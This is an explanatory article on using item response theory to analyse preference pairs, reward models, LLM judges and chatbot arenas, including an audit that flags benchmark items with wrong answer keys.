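# Item response theory for preference pairs: which comparisons reveal the quality of a model

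## Preference pairs and the item response model

Psychometricians developed item response theory, the branch of statistics behind standardised tests, in the 1950s and 1960s, and exams such as the Graduate Record Examination still use it. A plain exam score weights every question equally. Item response theory estimates properties of each question, chiefly how hard it is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. It estimates these together with the candidates' abilities from a single table of right and wrong answers. Over the past ten years researchers have applied the method to language models, and more recently to preference pairs, the comparisons that developers use to teach models which answers are better.

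A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and a verdict on which is better. The prompt might ask for a function that sorts a list, where one answer passes its unit tests and the other crashes. Or it might ask for a condolence note to a colleague, where one answer is formal, the other is warm, and an annotator preferred the warm one. Both pairs go into the dataset in the same form, and the verdict becomes the answer key if someone later uses the pair as a test question. But the first key rests on test results, while the second rests on one annotator's taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree about a preference, and that an annotator may reward length or a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

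### How pairs train and test models

Developers collect comparisons because people find them easier to give than numerical ratings. A rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 (an example from *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026) but still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a response to a prompt. They then use that score to train other models or to pick the best of several outputs.

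Getting from verdicts to scores takes a formula, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength r, and that

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a win probability of 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score therefore doesn't change any probability, and a reward of 8 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

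In the training step described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model scores the chosen and rejected answers in each pair, and the loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the chosen answer leads by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the rejected answer's. The data usually leave out how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer, so a near-tie and an obvious blunder are both recorded as one bit. The developers of Llama 2 added a margin to the loss for strong preferences, but Lambert notes that the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing smaller gains at scale.

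Developers can also use that same bit to test a reward model. They hold back some pairs, run the model on them, and count how often the keyed answer gets the higher score. They can test a judge the same way. A judge is a language model that reads the prompt and both answers and names the better one, and it needs no special training. The judging prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation, includes instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers, which suggests that both can bias judges.

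Such a test is usually scored by accuracy, which doesn't reflect which pairs a model got wrong. Two reward models that each get 80 out of 100 pairs right tie on a leaderboard, even if one missed twenty pairs in which the rejected answer contained a plain factual error and the other missed twenty in which the annotator could have gone either way.

### The response matrix and the curves

Item response theory starts from a table of individual responses instead of an average score. Each row is a test-taker, each column is an item (here a preference pair), and each cell records right or wrong. The table on Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* page has 19 judges, 350 pairs from knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and 2,897 recorded responses, so more than half of its cells are empty. The table on the lab's *RewardBench 2* page has 188 test-takers and 1,824 items. RewardBench 2 compares one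 best answer with several alternatives and gives partial credit for ties, so about 2% of its rows contain fractions.

The simplest model of such a table is the Rasch model. It gives each test-taker one number, the ability θ, and each item one number, the difficulty b, on the same scale:

P(right) = σ(θ − b).

This is the Bradley–Terry equation again. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, describes Bradley–Terry as the Rasch model with a second competitor in place of the item. The resemblance can be confusing when a reward model is tested on pairs, because σ then appears twice. The reward model uses σ to compare two answers, while the Rasch model uses it to compare a test-taker with a pair and doesn't include the answers' scores.

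Stanford AIMS Lab fitted a Rasch model, which uses one number per judge and one per pair, to 80% of the recorded cells in the JudgeBench matrix and used it to predict the rest. On the unseen cells, a randomly drawn right response got a higher predicted probability than a randomly drawn wrong one about 75% of the time, compared with 86% on the cells used for fitting. The model is therefore useful for prediction, but it leaves much unexplained. One of the 19 judges had no finite θ because its responses were all alike. When a test-taker gets everything right, for example, a higher θ always fits slightly better, so the estimate increases without limit.

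Under the Rasch model, the number of right answers contains everything the data have to offer about θ. The two reward models with 80 out of 100 would still tie. What separates them is a second number for each item, the discrimination a:

P(right) = σ(a(θ − b)).

In this two-parameter model, the plain count of right answers no longer suffices. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that it is replaced by a count that weights each right answer by the discrimination of its item. Missing twenty pairs with high discrimination therefore lowers this count more than missing twenty with low discrimination.

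Pairs need two further numbers, because a model that knows nothing will still be right half the time. The four-parameter model, which Barton and Lord introduced in 1981, is

P(right) = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fitted this curve to 114 models' responses to preference pairs and multiple-choice questions. For a preference pair, the letters mean the following.

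The difficulty b is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its floor c and its ceiling d. *The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory* (de Ayala, 2022) gives the curve's height at b as (c + d)/2, which is 0.75 for a pair with a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 1. People who remember difficulty as the point where the chance of success is 50% will misread every pair, because guessing alone gives that chance.

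The discrimination a sets how steep the curve is at b. When a is large, models just below b do little better than a coin toss on the pair, while models just above b are almost certain to get it right. When a is close to zero, the curve is almost flat, and strong models do hardly better than weak ones. The slope also depends on the floor c. With a ceiling of 1, the slope at b is 0.25a(1 − c), so for the same a, a floor of one half halves the slope compared with a floor of zero.

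The chance floor c is the probability of a correct answer that the curve approaches for very weak test-takers. Random guessing gives one half for a pair and one quarter for a choice among four answers. Real floors can be lower because wrong options differ in how attractive they are. For example, a weak reward model that gives high scores to long, tidy answers will do worse than chance on a pair whose rejected answer is long and tidy.

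The ceiling d is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model agrees with the key. For a sound pair, it should be close to 1. A lower value can mean that good models disagree about the pair, that the key is wrong, or that the pair is too hard for every model in the sample. If d is below c, the curve slopes downward, and stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones.

All four parameters are hard to estimate together. de Ayala gives two curves, one with a = 0.8, b = −0.05 and a floor of c = 0.435, the other with a = 0.56, b = −1.8 and no floor. Their difficulties are nearly two units apart, yet the curves differ by less than 0.01 between θ = −1 and θ = 1, so telling them apart requires some weak test-takers. He recommends more than 1,000 test-takers for fitting the floor along with a and b. Response matrices for language models cover dozens of models, or a couple of hundred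 at best, so I'd trust a published a or c for a single pair much less than an average over many pairs.

### What the discrimination belongs to

Researchers have built tests around pairs in three ways that look alike on paper, and the word "discrimination" attaches to something different in each.

Most often, the test-takers are reward models or judges, and their choices are scored against a fixed answer key. Each item is a whole pair with both answers held fixed, and the discrimination parameter *a* describes that pair. Changing either answer creates a new item with its own response curve.

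Two chatbots answer the same prompt, and a voter or a reward model picks the winner, so there is no answer key. The item is the prompt, and the test-taker is the pair of chatbots. The simplest curve is P(i beats j) = σ(a(θ_i − θ_j)), where a describes how reliably the better chatbot wins on that prompt. A prompt that only asks for a greeting would have an a near zero. If each answer has strength a(θ − b), the difficulty b cancels when one strength is subtracted from the other. *DualEval* (2026) still keeps a difficulty for each question. It uses a reward model's verdicts and counts two low-scoring answers as a failure by both chatbots, which gives evidence about the question and not only about the gap between the chatbots.

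The respondents can also be people. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) fitted the two-parameter curve to listeners' responses to pairs of songs, in a study of whether people can tell when music is AI-made. The discrimination *a* describes a pair of songs, and the ability describes a listener. A pair that separates careful listeners from careless ones may not separate reward models, so a discrimination estimated on people doesn't necessarily carry over to machines, or vice versa.

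In a fourth use of the word, discrimination is a property of the judge. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, write the probability that judge k puts chatbot i above chatbot j as σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j)), where s is a chatbot's quality and γ is the judge's discrimination. A judge with a large γ reliably picks the better chatbot even when the difference in quality is small, while a judge with γ near zero chooses almost at random. *Who can we trust?* (2026) adds a similar term for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) also uses the letters a and b, but its a is a judge's responsiveness to the preference that the panel of judges shares, and its b is the judge's bias towards whichever answer is labelled A.

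These models are for data without an answer key, so a high γ doesn't show that a judge is accurate. Xu and colleagues note that γ measures agreement with the ranking that the model has inferred from the judges' own verdicts. If most judges on a panel like long answers, a judge who likes them very consistently will get a high γ. When a single judge decides every contest, its γ multiplies the a of every prompt, so the two can't be estimated separately from the data.

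### What one response is worth

Discrimination describes an item's response curve, but a test designer also wants to know how much a single response narrows the estimate of θ. Item information measures this. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* defines it as Fisher information, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood. The more sharply the likelihood curves around its peak, the fewer values of θ remain plausible.

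For a right-or-wrong response the derivation is short. Write y = 1 for right and y = 0 for wrong. The log-likelihood of one response is y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P). Its derivative with respect to θ is P′(y − P)/(P(1 − P)), where P′ is the slope of the curve. The information equals the variance of that derivative, and since y has variance P(1 − P), this comes to

I(θ) = (P′)² / (P(1 − P)).

The numerator is the square of the rate at which the chance of a right answer changes with ability. The denominator is the variance of a single right-or-wrong response. A pair is informative at ability levels where its curve is steep relative to that variance.

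With no floor and a ceiling of 1, the slope is P′ = aP(1 − P), and the information simplifies to a²P(1 − P). It peaks at 0.25a² when θ = b and P is one half, so doubling the discrimination a quadruples the peak information from a response.

A guessing floor of one half lowers the slope at θ = b from 0.25a to 0.125a and raises P to 0.75, where the variance P(1 − P) is 0.1875. The information is then 0.0156a²/0.1875, or about 0.083a², a third of its value without guessing. A designer therefore needs three two-way pairs to get as much information as one question without guessing would give at the same a and b. Offering four answers lowers the floor to one quarter and raises the information to 0.15a², which is a good statistical reason for RewardBench 2 to offer more than two.

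A low ceiling costs more than one might expect. Take a pair with a floor of one half on which even the best models match the key only nine times in ten. At θ = b the information falls from 0.083a² to 0.048a², a loss of over 40%. The general formula, which Magis (2013), in *A note on the item information function of the four-parameter logistic model*, studied in detail, is

I(θ) = a²(P − c)²(d − P)² / ((d − c)² P(1 − P)).

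The floor also moves the peak of the information curve. *Evaluating assessment via item response theory utilizing information function with R* (Tan, 2024) gives a formula for the shift. With a floor of one half, the peak is 0.48/a above b. Right answers from weak test-takers are mostly luck, so a pair is most informative for test-takers whose ability is slightly above its difficulty.

If the responses are independent, the information from each item adds up to a total I, and the standard error of θ is 1/√I. A test with total information 4 therefore gives a standard error of 0.5 for ability.

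### Two pairs and three models

Suppose two pairs have the same difficulty, b = 0, with a floor of one half and a ceiling of 1. The sharp pair has discrimination a = 2 and the flat pair has a = 0.5. Three reward models with abilities −1, 0 and 1 score both pairs.

| Reward model | Sharp pair: P(right) | Sharp pair: information | Flat pair: P(right) | Flat pair: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
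| Weak (θ = −1) | 0.56 | 0.045 | 0.69 | 0.016 |
| Middling (θ = 0) | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.75 | 0.021 |
| Strong (θ = 1) | 0.94 | 0.197 | 0.81 | 0.023 |

Average accuracy across the three models is 75% on both pairs, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would show no difference between the pairs. But the sharp pair gives sixteen times as much information about the middling model. Estimating that model's quality with a standard error of 0.5 takes 12 pairs like the sharp one, or 192 like the flat one.

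Most of the evidence comes from mistakes. On the sharp pair, a wrong answer is 7.4 times as likely from the weak model as from the strong one, but a right answer is only 1.7 times as likely from the strong model, because the weak model often guesses right.

The advantage of the sharp pair also depends on the ability of the model being tested. For the weak model it shrinks to a factor of about three. For a still weaker model, at θ = −2, it reverses. The flat pair gives 0.010 and the sharp pair 0.001, because a model that weak chooses almost at random on the sharp pair. A claim that a pair discriminates well should therefore specify the ability at which it does.

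### What the model assumes

All of this arithmetic depends on three assumptions, and preference data strain each of them.

One assumption of the item response model is that a single ability, θ, drives every response. A reward model that is good at mathematics but poor at spotting unsafe advice violates this assumption, because no single θ can place it correctly on both kinds of pair. Land and Bikel concede that one θ per model may be too strong a constraint for specialised models. The fitted values also depend on the mix of pairs in the test. If most of the pairs are mathematical, θ will mostly measure mathematical ability, and a pair about tone will get a low discrimination a even if it separates models well on tone.

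Another assumption is that, once θ is known, a right answer on one pair does not help predict the answer on the next. Pairs from the same prompt can violate this. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and nine answers yield 36 pairs. Lambert describes these comparisons as so closely correlated that a reward model overfits when trained on them as if they were unrelated. In a test, de Ayala notes, dependent items make the total information look higher than it is, so estimates of θ seem more precise than they are. Test-takers can also depend on each other. Many language models share training data or descend from the same base model, so a hundred of them may amount to far fewer independent test-takers.

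The item response model also treats the key as correct. Land and Bikel show a pair about business etiquette in Japan in which the keyed answer states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the rejected answer covers hierarchy, titles and punctuality. A well-informed model loses a mark on this pair. With enough models in the matrix, such a pair is detectable because the strong models fail it. The condolence note is a harder case because there may be no fact about which answer is better, and "ability" on that pair would then mean agreement with whoever wrote the key.

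A reward model computes the same two scores for a pair every time, so it is either always right or always wrong on that pair. The probability P can then only describe the share of right answers among test-takers of similar ability. A judge that samples its output can answer the same pair many times. Stanford AIMS Lab observes that this lets researchers estimate P directly and check the shape of the curve, which is impossible with people because they remember the question.

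### Why the scale of ability is a convention

The response matrix doesn't fix a zero or a unit for θ. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves each θ − b unchanged, and doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every a leaves each a(θ − b) unchanged. The model fits the data equally well in every case, so the analyst has to choose a scale. De Rizzo Meneghetti and Aquino Junior (2017), in *Application and Simulation of Computerized Adaptive Tests Through the Package catsim*, describe the common scale, on which abilities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Land and Bikel use the same scale, with a penalty that pulls the fitted abilities towards that mean and standard deviation.

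This choice of scale causes no problems within one study, but it can make comparisons between studies misleading. An ability of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the models in that sample, and discrimination is the steepness of the curve per standard deviation of that sample. Suppose one research group fits the sharp pair from the example on a broad mix of old and new models and gets a = 2. A second group that uses only recent models, whose abilities spread half as widely, will get a = 1 for the same pair and the same curve. Some software also multiplies a by 1.7, an old convention that Tan follows, and this changes the published numbers again. The discriminations of two kinds of pair can be compared safely when both are in the same matrix, on the same scale, and with the same test-takers.

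## Choosing prompts for comparing chatbots by human vote

Researchers who compare chatbots by human vote pay for every judgement, and votes on a prompt that both chatbots answer equally well don't show which is better. In *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Sedoc and Ungar (2020) tried to identify which prompts were worth paying people to judge. As far as they knew, nobody had applied item response theory to chatbots before. They treated each pair of chatbots as a test-taker, whose ability θ is how much better one chatbot is than the other.

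The study used 200 short prompts that Vinyals and Le wrote by hand in 2015 for NCM, an early neural chatbot. Crowd workers saw a prompt with two answers and picked the better one or declared a tie. Three workers judged each prompt and were paid a cent per judgment, so comparing two chatbots on the whole set cost about $7. A prompt's score is the number of votes for chatbot B minus the number for chatbot A, so it ranges from −3 to 3. When asked "Are you a robot?", chatbot A replied "and you are?" and chatbot B replied "i am a robot". All three workers chose B's reply, for a score of 3. When asked "are you a leader or a follower?", one chatbot replied "leader" and the other "follower". All three workers called a tie, for a score of 0.

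A score of 0 can also hide a disagreement. On "do you run faster if someone chases you?", one worker preferred A, one preferred B and one called it a tie. The net vote is the same as for the leader-or-follower prompt, where nobody had a preference. Agreement was generally low, with Fleiss' kappa ranging from 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 means raters agree no more than by chance and 1 means they agree perfectly. Sedoc and Ungar also discarded workers whose choices didn't correlate with other people's, which removed about 7% of the annotations. This filter removes careless workers, but it can also remove careful ones with unusual taste.

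### The graded model

A curve for right and wrong answers can't describe a score with seven levels. Sedoc and Ungar therefore fitted a graded model, which has one curve for each step up the scale:

P(score ≥ c) = σ(a(θ − b_c)), for c = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3.

Each prompt has one discrimination a and six thresholds b_c. B has an even chance of winning the vote when its lead is b_1, and of winning all three votes when its lead is b_3. The probability of scoring exactly c is P(score ≥ c) − P(score ≥ c + 1). A prompt is therefore "hard" if a chatbot needs a large lead before the workers vote for it.

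Suppose a prompt has thresholds −1.5, −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5, and chatbot B leads by θ = 1. If a = 2, B wins the vote with probability 0.80 and loses it with probability 0.07. If a = 0.5, B wins with probability 0.59 and loses with probability 0.34. A tester therefore needs far more prompts with a = 0.5 to be sure that B is better.

Each pair of chatbots has its own θ, so the results need not form a single ranking. Cakechat, one of the systems in the study, beat a model trained on Twitter. A model trained on film subtitles came close to a significant win over Cakechat but only tied with the Twitter model.

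### What the best hundred prompts achieved

Some of the 200 prompts were near-copies of each other, such as "my name is david . what is my name ?" and the same question with "john". Counting both would overstate the evidence, so Sedoc and Ungar merged prompts whose scores had a correlation above 0.6, which removed six prompts.

The researchers had 20 comparisons between systems, counting two sets of human-written replies as systems. They estimated each prompt's discrimination from 19 of the comparisons, kept the prompts with the highest values, and measured the standard error of θ in the twentieth. The best 100 prompts gave the same standard error as all 200, while 100 random prompts gave a significantly higher one. If all 200 had been equally informative, halving the set would have raised the standard error by about 41%, so the discarded 100 must have contributed very little. On a second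 set, from film dialogue, they cut 1,000 prompts to 150 with a negligible loss of accuracy.

The most discriminating prompts usually weren't the hardest. When a question is too hard for both chatbots, one may reply that it doesn't know and the other that it isn't sure what to say, so the workers have little reason to prefer either. Sedoc and Ungar also divided the systems into a better and a worse group and selected prompts separately for each, which gave lower standard errors than using one list for all systems. They expect the question about David's name to separate weak chatbots, and "what is the purpose of being intelligent ?" to separate those close to human level. They had to split the data to find this difference because θ measures only the gap between two chatbots, and the graded model has no term for their overall quality.

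The estimates for single prompts are unreliable because each prompt has seven parameters fitted to only 20 scores. NCM also appears in eight of the 20 comparisons, so the test-takers aren't independent. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that this combination of few test-takers and many items differs from the human testing for which psychometricians built their tools.

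Even if the standard error is small, a different chatbot may win on the best hundred prompts than on the full set. Prompts on which workers disagree tend to score near zero whichever chatbot is better, so they get a low discrimination and are left out of the best hundred. One exchange that Sedoc and Ungar call uninformative ends in "Ok", after which almost any reply is valid. The same is true of many prompts that depend on taste.

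### Finding decisive prompts before the vote

Sedoc and Ungar needed votes on a prompt before they could rate it. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, ranked prompts from the chatbots' answers alone. They computed how far the probabilities that one chatbot had assigned to the words of its own answer diverged from those the other had assigned to the words of its own. Then they collected votes and checked whether ties were rarer near the top of the ranking.

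Prompts differ in how much a vote on the answers reveals about the chatbots. Two example prompts each ask for a sentence containing three given words. For "kitchen, sit, table", one chatbot wrote that a man sits at a table in a kitchen, and the other wrote that the kitchen sits at the table. For "jump, pool, swimsuit", both wrote sensible sentences, so a vote on them reveals little about which chatbot is better.

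Among the fifth of prompts ranked highest by KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), ties fell by 55% between two sizes of Flan-T5 and by 22% between two sizes of Dolly, but rose by 1.4% between a Flan-T5 model and a Dolly model. Boubdir and colleagues point out that models from different families tie less often anyway, so there are fewer ties to remove.

Fewer ties don't necessarily mean higher discrimination, because a decisive vote can still go to the weaker chatbot. Boubdir and colleagues checked that the top 20% to 30% of their prompts ranked the chatbots in the same order as the full set, using Elo ratings, a system from chess. But the two Dolly models ended less than six Elo points apart, which implies that the stronger one wins 50.8% of the time, so recovering their order is a weak test. The choice of measure also matters. In *Sample Efficient Ranking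 of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026), selecting the answers with the least overlap in wording saved votes over random selection in fewer than half of the trials.

### How many votes a comparison takes

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, is more pessimistic about what prompt selection can do. If p is the better chatbot's share of the votes, excluding ties, its margin is δ = p − 0.5. A tester needs about 2.63/δ² votes to have a 90% chance of detecting that margin at the 5% significance level. This means 263 votes for a chatbot that wins 60% of the time and 731 for one that wins 56%. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, Lee found 34 pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. Six had a margin of 0.10 or less, and detecting the median margin among those six would take about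 500 votes.

Lee proves that moving votes to prompts with large margins doesn't help much when the differences are spread evenly over all types of prompt, even though the information in a vote grows roughly with δ². In that case, no scheme does substantially better in the worst case than collecting votes on each type in proportion to how common it is.

Lee then replayed existing votes, using some to find promising types of prompt and the rest on those types. On Arena data, with prompts grouped by broad features such as language, this brought no gain. On MT-Bench, which has a fixed list of questions, the average chance of detecting a difference rose from 6.7% to 8.1%. These results don't contradict Sedoc and Ungar, because they already knew each prompt's discrimination from 19 earlier comparisons, while Lee's procedure had to use some of its limited votes to learn which prompts to choose.

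Lee concludes that curated prompt sets such as MT-Bench make differences between chatbots easier to detect because they produce larger margins and about 1.5 times less variance between prompts. The evidence for larger margins is mixed. In samples of 50 votes, the median test statistic was higher on MT-Bench (6.56) than on Arena (3.87). But among the well-sampled pairs, the median margin was lower on MT-Bench (0.285 versus 0.321), as was the tenth percentile.

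The variance figure has a different problem, which is that on Arena it counts disagreement between voters as a difference between prompts. Lee measured how much the win rate of one chatbot over another varies from prompt to prompt, and got a median variance of 0.102 on Arena and 0.066 on MT-Bench. But more than 99.9% of the Arena prompts had only one vote for a given pair, so the win rate on each of those prompts is 0 or 1. The variance of such win rates is p(1 − p), where p is their average, whether or not the prompts differ. MT-Bench has several votes per question, which let Lee separate out a further 0.015 of variance within prompts. Adding this to the MT-Bench figure gives 0.081 and reduces the ratio of Arena's variance to MT-Bench's from 1.5 to about 1.3.

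Lee also looked at BigCodeArena, where users can run the code before they vote. Of its 66 pairs, 27 had a margin of 0.10 or less, a larger share than on Chatbot Arena. The comparison is rough, because the chatbots differ and the minimum number of votes was only ten, but running the code didn't make every contest decisive. Lee attributes this to people also caring about readability, efficiency and the look of the interface. Code is a checkable domain when a test decides the result, but taste can still influence a human vote on code.

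### Why arena prompts have no curves

Live arenas have collected millions of votes, but these votes are poorly suited to estimating the discrimination of prompts. A prompt's curve describes how the vote changes from one pair of chatbots to another, and a typical arena prompt is given to only one pair. The page for Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists 128,287 items and 53 test-takers, and notes that cells in the same column belong to different prompts because users almost never give the same prompt to several pairs.

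One vote is not enough to estimate a prompt's discrimination, a, because the best-fitting value is plus or minus infinity, just as a judge whose responses are all alike has no finite estimate of θ. Even if one chatbot is known to lead by exactly 1, estimating an a of 1 with a standard error of 0.25 would take about 80 votes on the prompt.

Follow-up questions don't help, because the next vote concerns a new item. According to LMArena (2025), the successor to Chatbot Arena, the site draws two new chatbots after each vote and gives them the earlier conversation as context, including the winning answer.

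Some prompts recur, but they're an odd selection. LMArena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 contests from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from an earlier day. The repeats were mostly greetings, trick questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry", and prompts that one user gave to several pairs of chatbots in a row. In the last case, different chatbots answer the same prompt, but because only one person votes, the prompt's discrimination can't be separated from that person's reliability.

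Researchers can pool prompts into categories instead, but this treats every prompt in a category alike. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) applies this approach to the five most-compared chatbots in LMArena's release of 140,000 votes. These five were compared with one another only 3,325 times, or about 330 times per pair, and no chatbot consistently beat another within a broad category. Narrower categories would group more similar prompts but have even fewer votes.

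### A leaderboard for each prompt

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, get around the shortage by predicting from the text of the prompt. Questions about SQL, a database language, make up 0.6% of Arena prompts, and a stable SQL ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. By their reckoning the site would have to collect around a million votes to get them. So they trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes covering 130 chatbots. It takes a prompt z as input and outputs one Bradley–Terry strength for each chatbot, without seeing any answers:

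P(B beats A on z) = σ(θ_B(z) − θ_A(z)).

This way, votes on one SQL question help predict votes on the next. On 41,507 votes held back from training, the method's improvement over the general leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's improvement over a coin toss.

This model has no separate discrimination parameter. The spread of the chatbots' strengths on a prompt plays that role, since a prompt on which all 130 are equally strong doesn't separate them. If each chatbot's strength on a prompt were its general ability multiplied by a number a(z), that number would be the prompt's discrimination. With a positive a(z), however, the chatbots would rank in the same order on every prompt, whereas Frick and colleagues let the order vary. One variant adds a number for each prompt that sets how readily any two chatbots tie on it.

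The ranking of chatbots does seem to change from prompt to prompt. In January 2025 Frick and colleagues entered a router on Chatbot Arena that sent each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted strength. The router scored 1389, 25 points above the best single chatbot available to it, which would be hard to explain if one chatbot were best on every prompt. Their model also predicts that OpenAI's o1-mini is much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic and much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story.

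Fitting a single ability θ mostly to mathematical prompts would rank o1-mini above GPT-4o and give the horror-story prompt a low or even negative discrimination. A tester who keeps only the most discriminating prompts would then discard the prompt that revealed o1-mini's weakness.

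## An audit of reward-model benchmarks with 114 models

An item can also have low or negative discrimination because its answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel looked for bad keys by finding items that strong models get "wrong" more often than weak ones, then checked which reward models agree with the bad keys. Such errors can change a ranking substantially. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but ranked second after other researchers revised the faulty questions.

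### The models and the items

Land and Bikel collected responses to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. The responses came from 114 models dating from 2023 to 2026. Six of the models are reward models, which scored each answer. The other 108 are general language models, which had to justify their choice.

RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench consist of preference pairs. Each item in RewardBench 2 has one good answer and three worse ones. The remaining three benchmarks are factual tests with four options per question: GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and of MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems.

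The audit covers five of the six domains in RewardBench 2. It omits Ties, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *RewardBench 2* as a test with several right answers per question, such as the colours of the rainbow. These questions have no single keyed answer to audit.

Nearly half of the items, 10,324, come from RM-Bench. Its developers wrote the good and the bad answer to each prompt in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and paired them in different combinations. A mistake in an original pair can therefore appear in several items.

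### From responses to a flag

Land and Bikel first dropped items that can't show whether stronger models do better. They dropped 137 items on which the general models' most common answer was tied or invalid. In one of these, both responses solve a programming task with the same loop. They also dropped 1,685 items on which every general model gave the same answer, usually the one marked correct in the benchmark.

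In 27 cases, though, every general model rejected the keyed answer, and Land and Bikel read these by hand. Fifteen come from the hard chat pairs in RM-Bench. For a prompt about how to make escargot, the keyed answer is a one-sentence summary, while the other answer gives ingredients, measurements and an oven temperature.

This left 19,164 items. Wrong keys among them would make strong models look weaker for choosing the better answer, so Land and Bikel screened the items before estimating each model's ability, θ. For each item, they computed the correlation r between the models' results on that item and their average accuracy on the rest of its subset, such as the mathematics pairs in JudgeBench. A sound item should have a positive r, since models that do well on the rest of the subset should tend to do well on it. They estimated θ from only the 16,300 items with r above 0.2. For this estimate,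 they fixed the floor at chance and the ceiling at 1, and gave all items in a subset the same discrimination.

They then held every ability θ fixed and fitted each of the 19,164 items separately, with its own a, b, c and d. Each fit therefore estimates only four numbers, whereas fitting everything together would involve about 80,000.

A low ceiling d can flag a suspect item, but d is a poor way to rank items. The fit gave 12,357 items a ceiling above 0.999 and 151 items a ceiling below 0.001, so d barely distinguishes the items within either group. The fit also sometimes settled on the wrong curve. It gave one RewardBench 2 item with a wrong key d = 0.73, but found a ceiling of zero when Land and Bikel started the search from a falling curve.

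They therefore fitted each item twice more, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0, and compared the two:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1).

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the responses, averaged over the models. A positive Δℓ means the curve with a ceiling of zero fits better, and the item gets a flag. Flags went to 874 items, or about 5%.

### Why a wrong key makes the curve fall

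Imagine a pair in which the key names the worse answer. Weak models can't tell the two answers apart, so they guess and match the key about half the time. Stronger models recognise the better answer and choose it, which counts as an error. The chance of matching the key therefore falls from one half towards zero as ability rises. With d set to 0, the four-parameter curve has exactly this shape:

P(right) = c(1 − σ(a(θ − b))).

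Suppose 40 weak models and 60 strong ones respond to such a pair, and 20 of the weak models but none of the strong ones match the key. A falling curve can pass through 0.5 for the weak group and 0 for the strong group, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.28. A curve with a ceiling of 1 can't fall, so its best fit is flat at 0.2, the overall share of matches, which gives −0.50. The difference is Δℓ = 0.22, so the pair gets a flag.

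Now suppose the key is correct but the pair is very hard. The best 20 of the 100 models get it right, and the other 80 choose at random. A rising curve gives −0.55, while the best curve that can't rise gives −0.67. Δℓ is therefore −0.12, and the pair isn't flagged even though most models did no better than chance.

### How often the flags were right

Reviewing some 20,000 items by hand was impractical, so Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, judge the keys. For each item, it read arguments from up to three models for the keyed answer and from up to three for the main alternative. It then labelled the key correct, wrong or subjective (both answers were acceptable). GPT-5.4 judged the key wrong for 95% of the 200 items with the highest Δℓ.

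That figure leaves subjective items out of the count. When Land and Bikel counted them as well, 81% of all 874 flagged items had a wrong or subjective key, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. They also tried simpler ways of ranking the same items:

| Items ranked by | Wrong keys in top 100 | Wrong keys in top 200 | Wrong or subjective keys in top 874 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling comparison (Δℓ) | 98.0% | 95.0% | 81.0% |
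| Errors by the ten strongest models | 89.0% | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| Classifier trained on a, b, c and d | 93.0% | 90.0% | 74.0% |
| Low ceiling d, all parameters fitted at once | 92.1% | 89.5% | 74.0% |
| Low correlation r | 98.0% | 88.0% | 67.2% |
| Low ceiling d, after fixing θ | 95.0% | 87.0% | 73.8% |
| GLAD, an older method for combining annotators' labels | 94.0% | 81.5% | 67.7% |
| Errors by all models, weighted by ability | 86.0% | 80.5% | 70.3% |
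| Errors by all models | 80.0% | 73.5% | 66.2% |
| Low discrimination a, two-parameter model | 95.0% | 72.5% | 70.9% |

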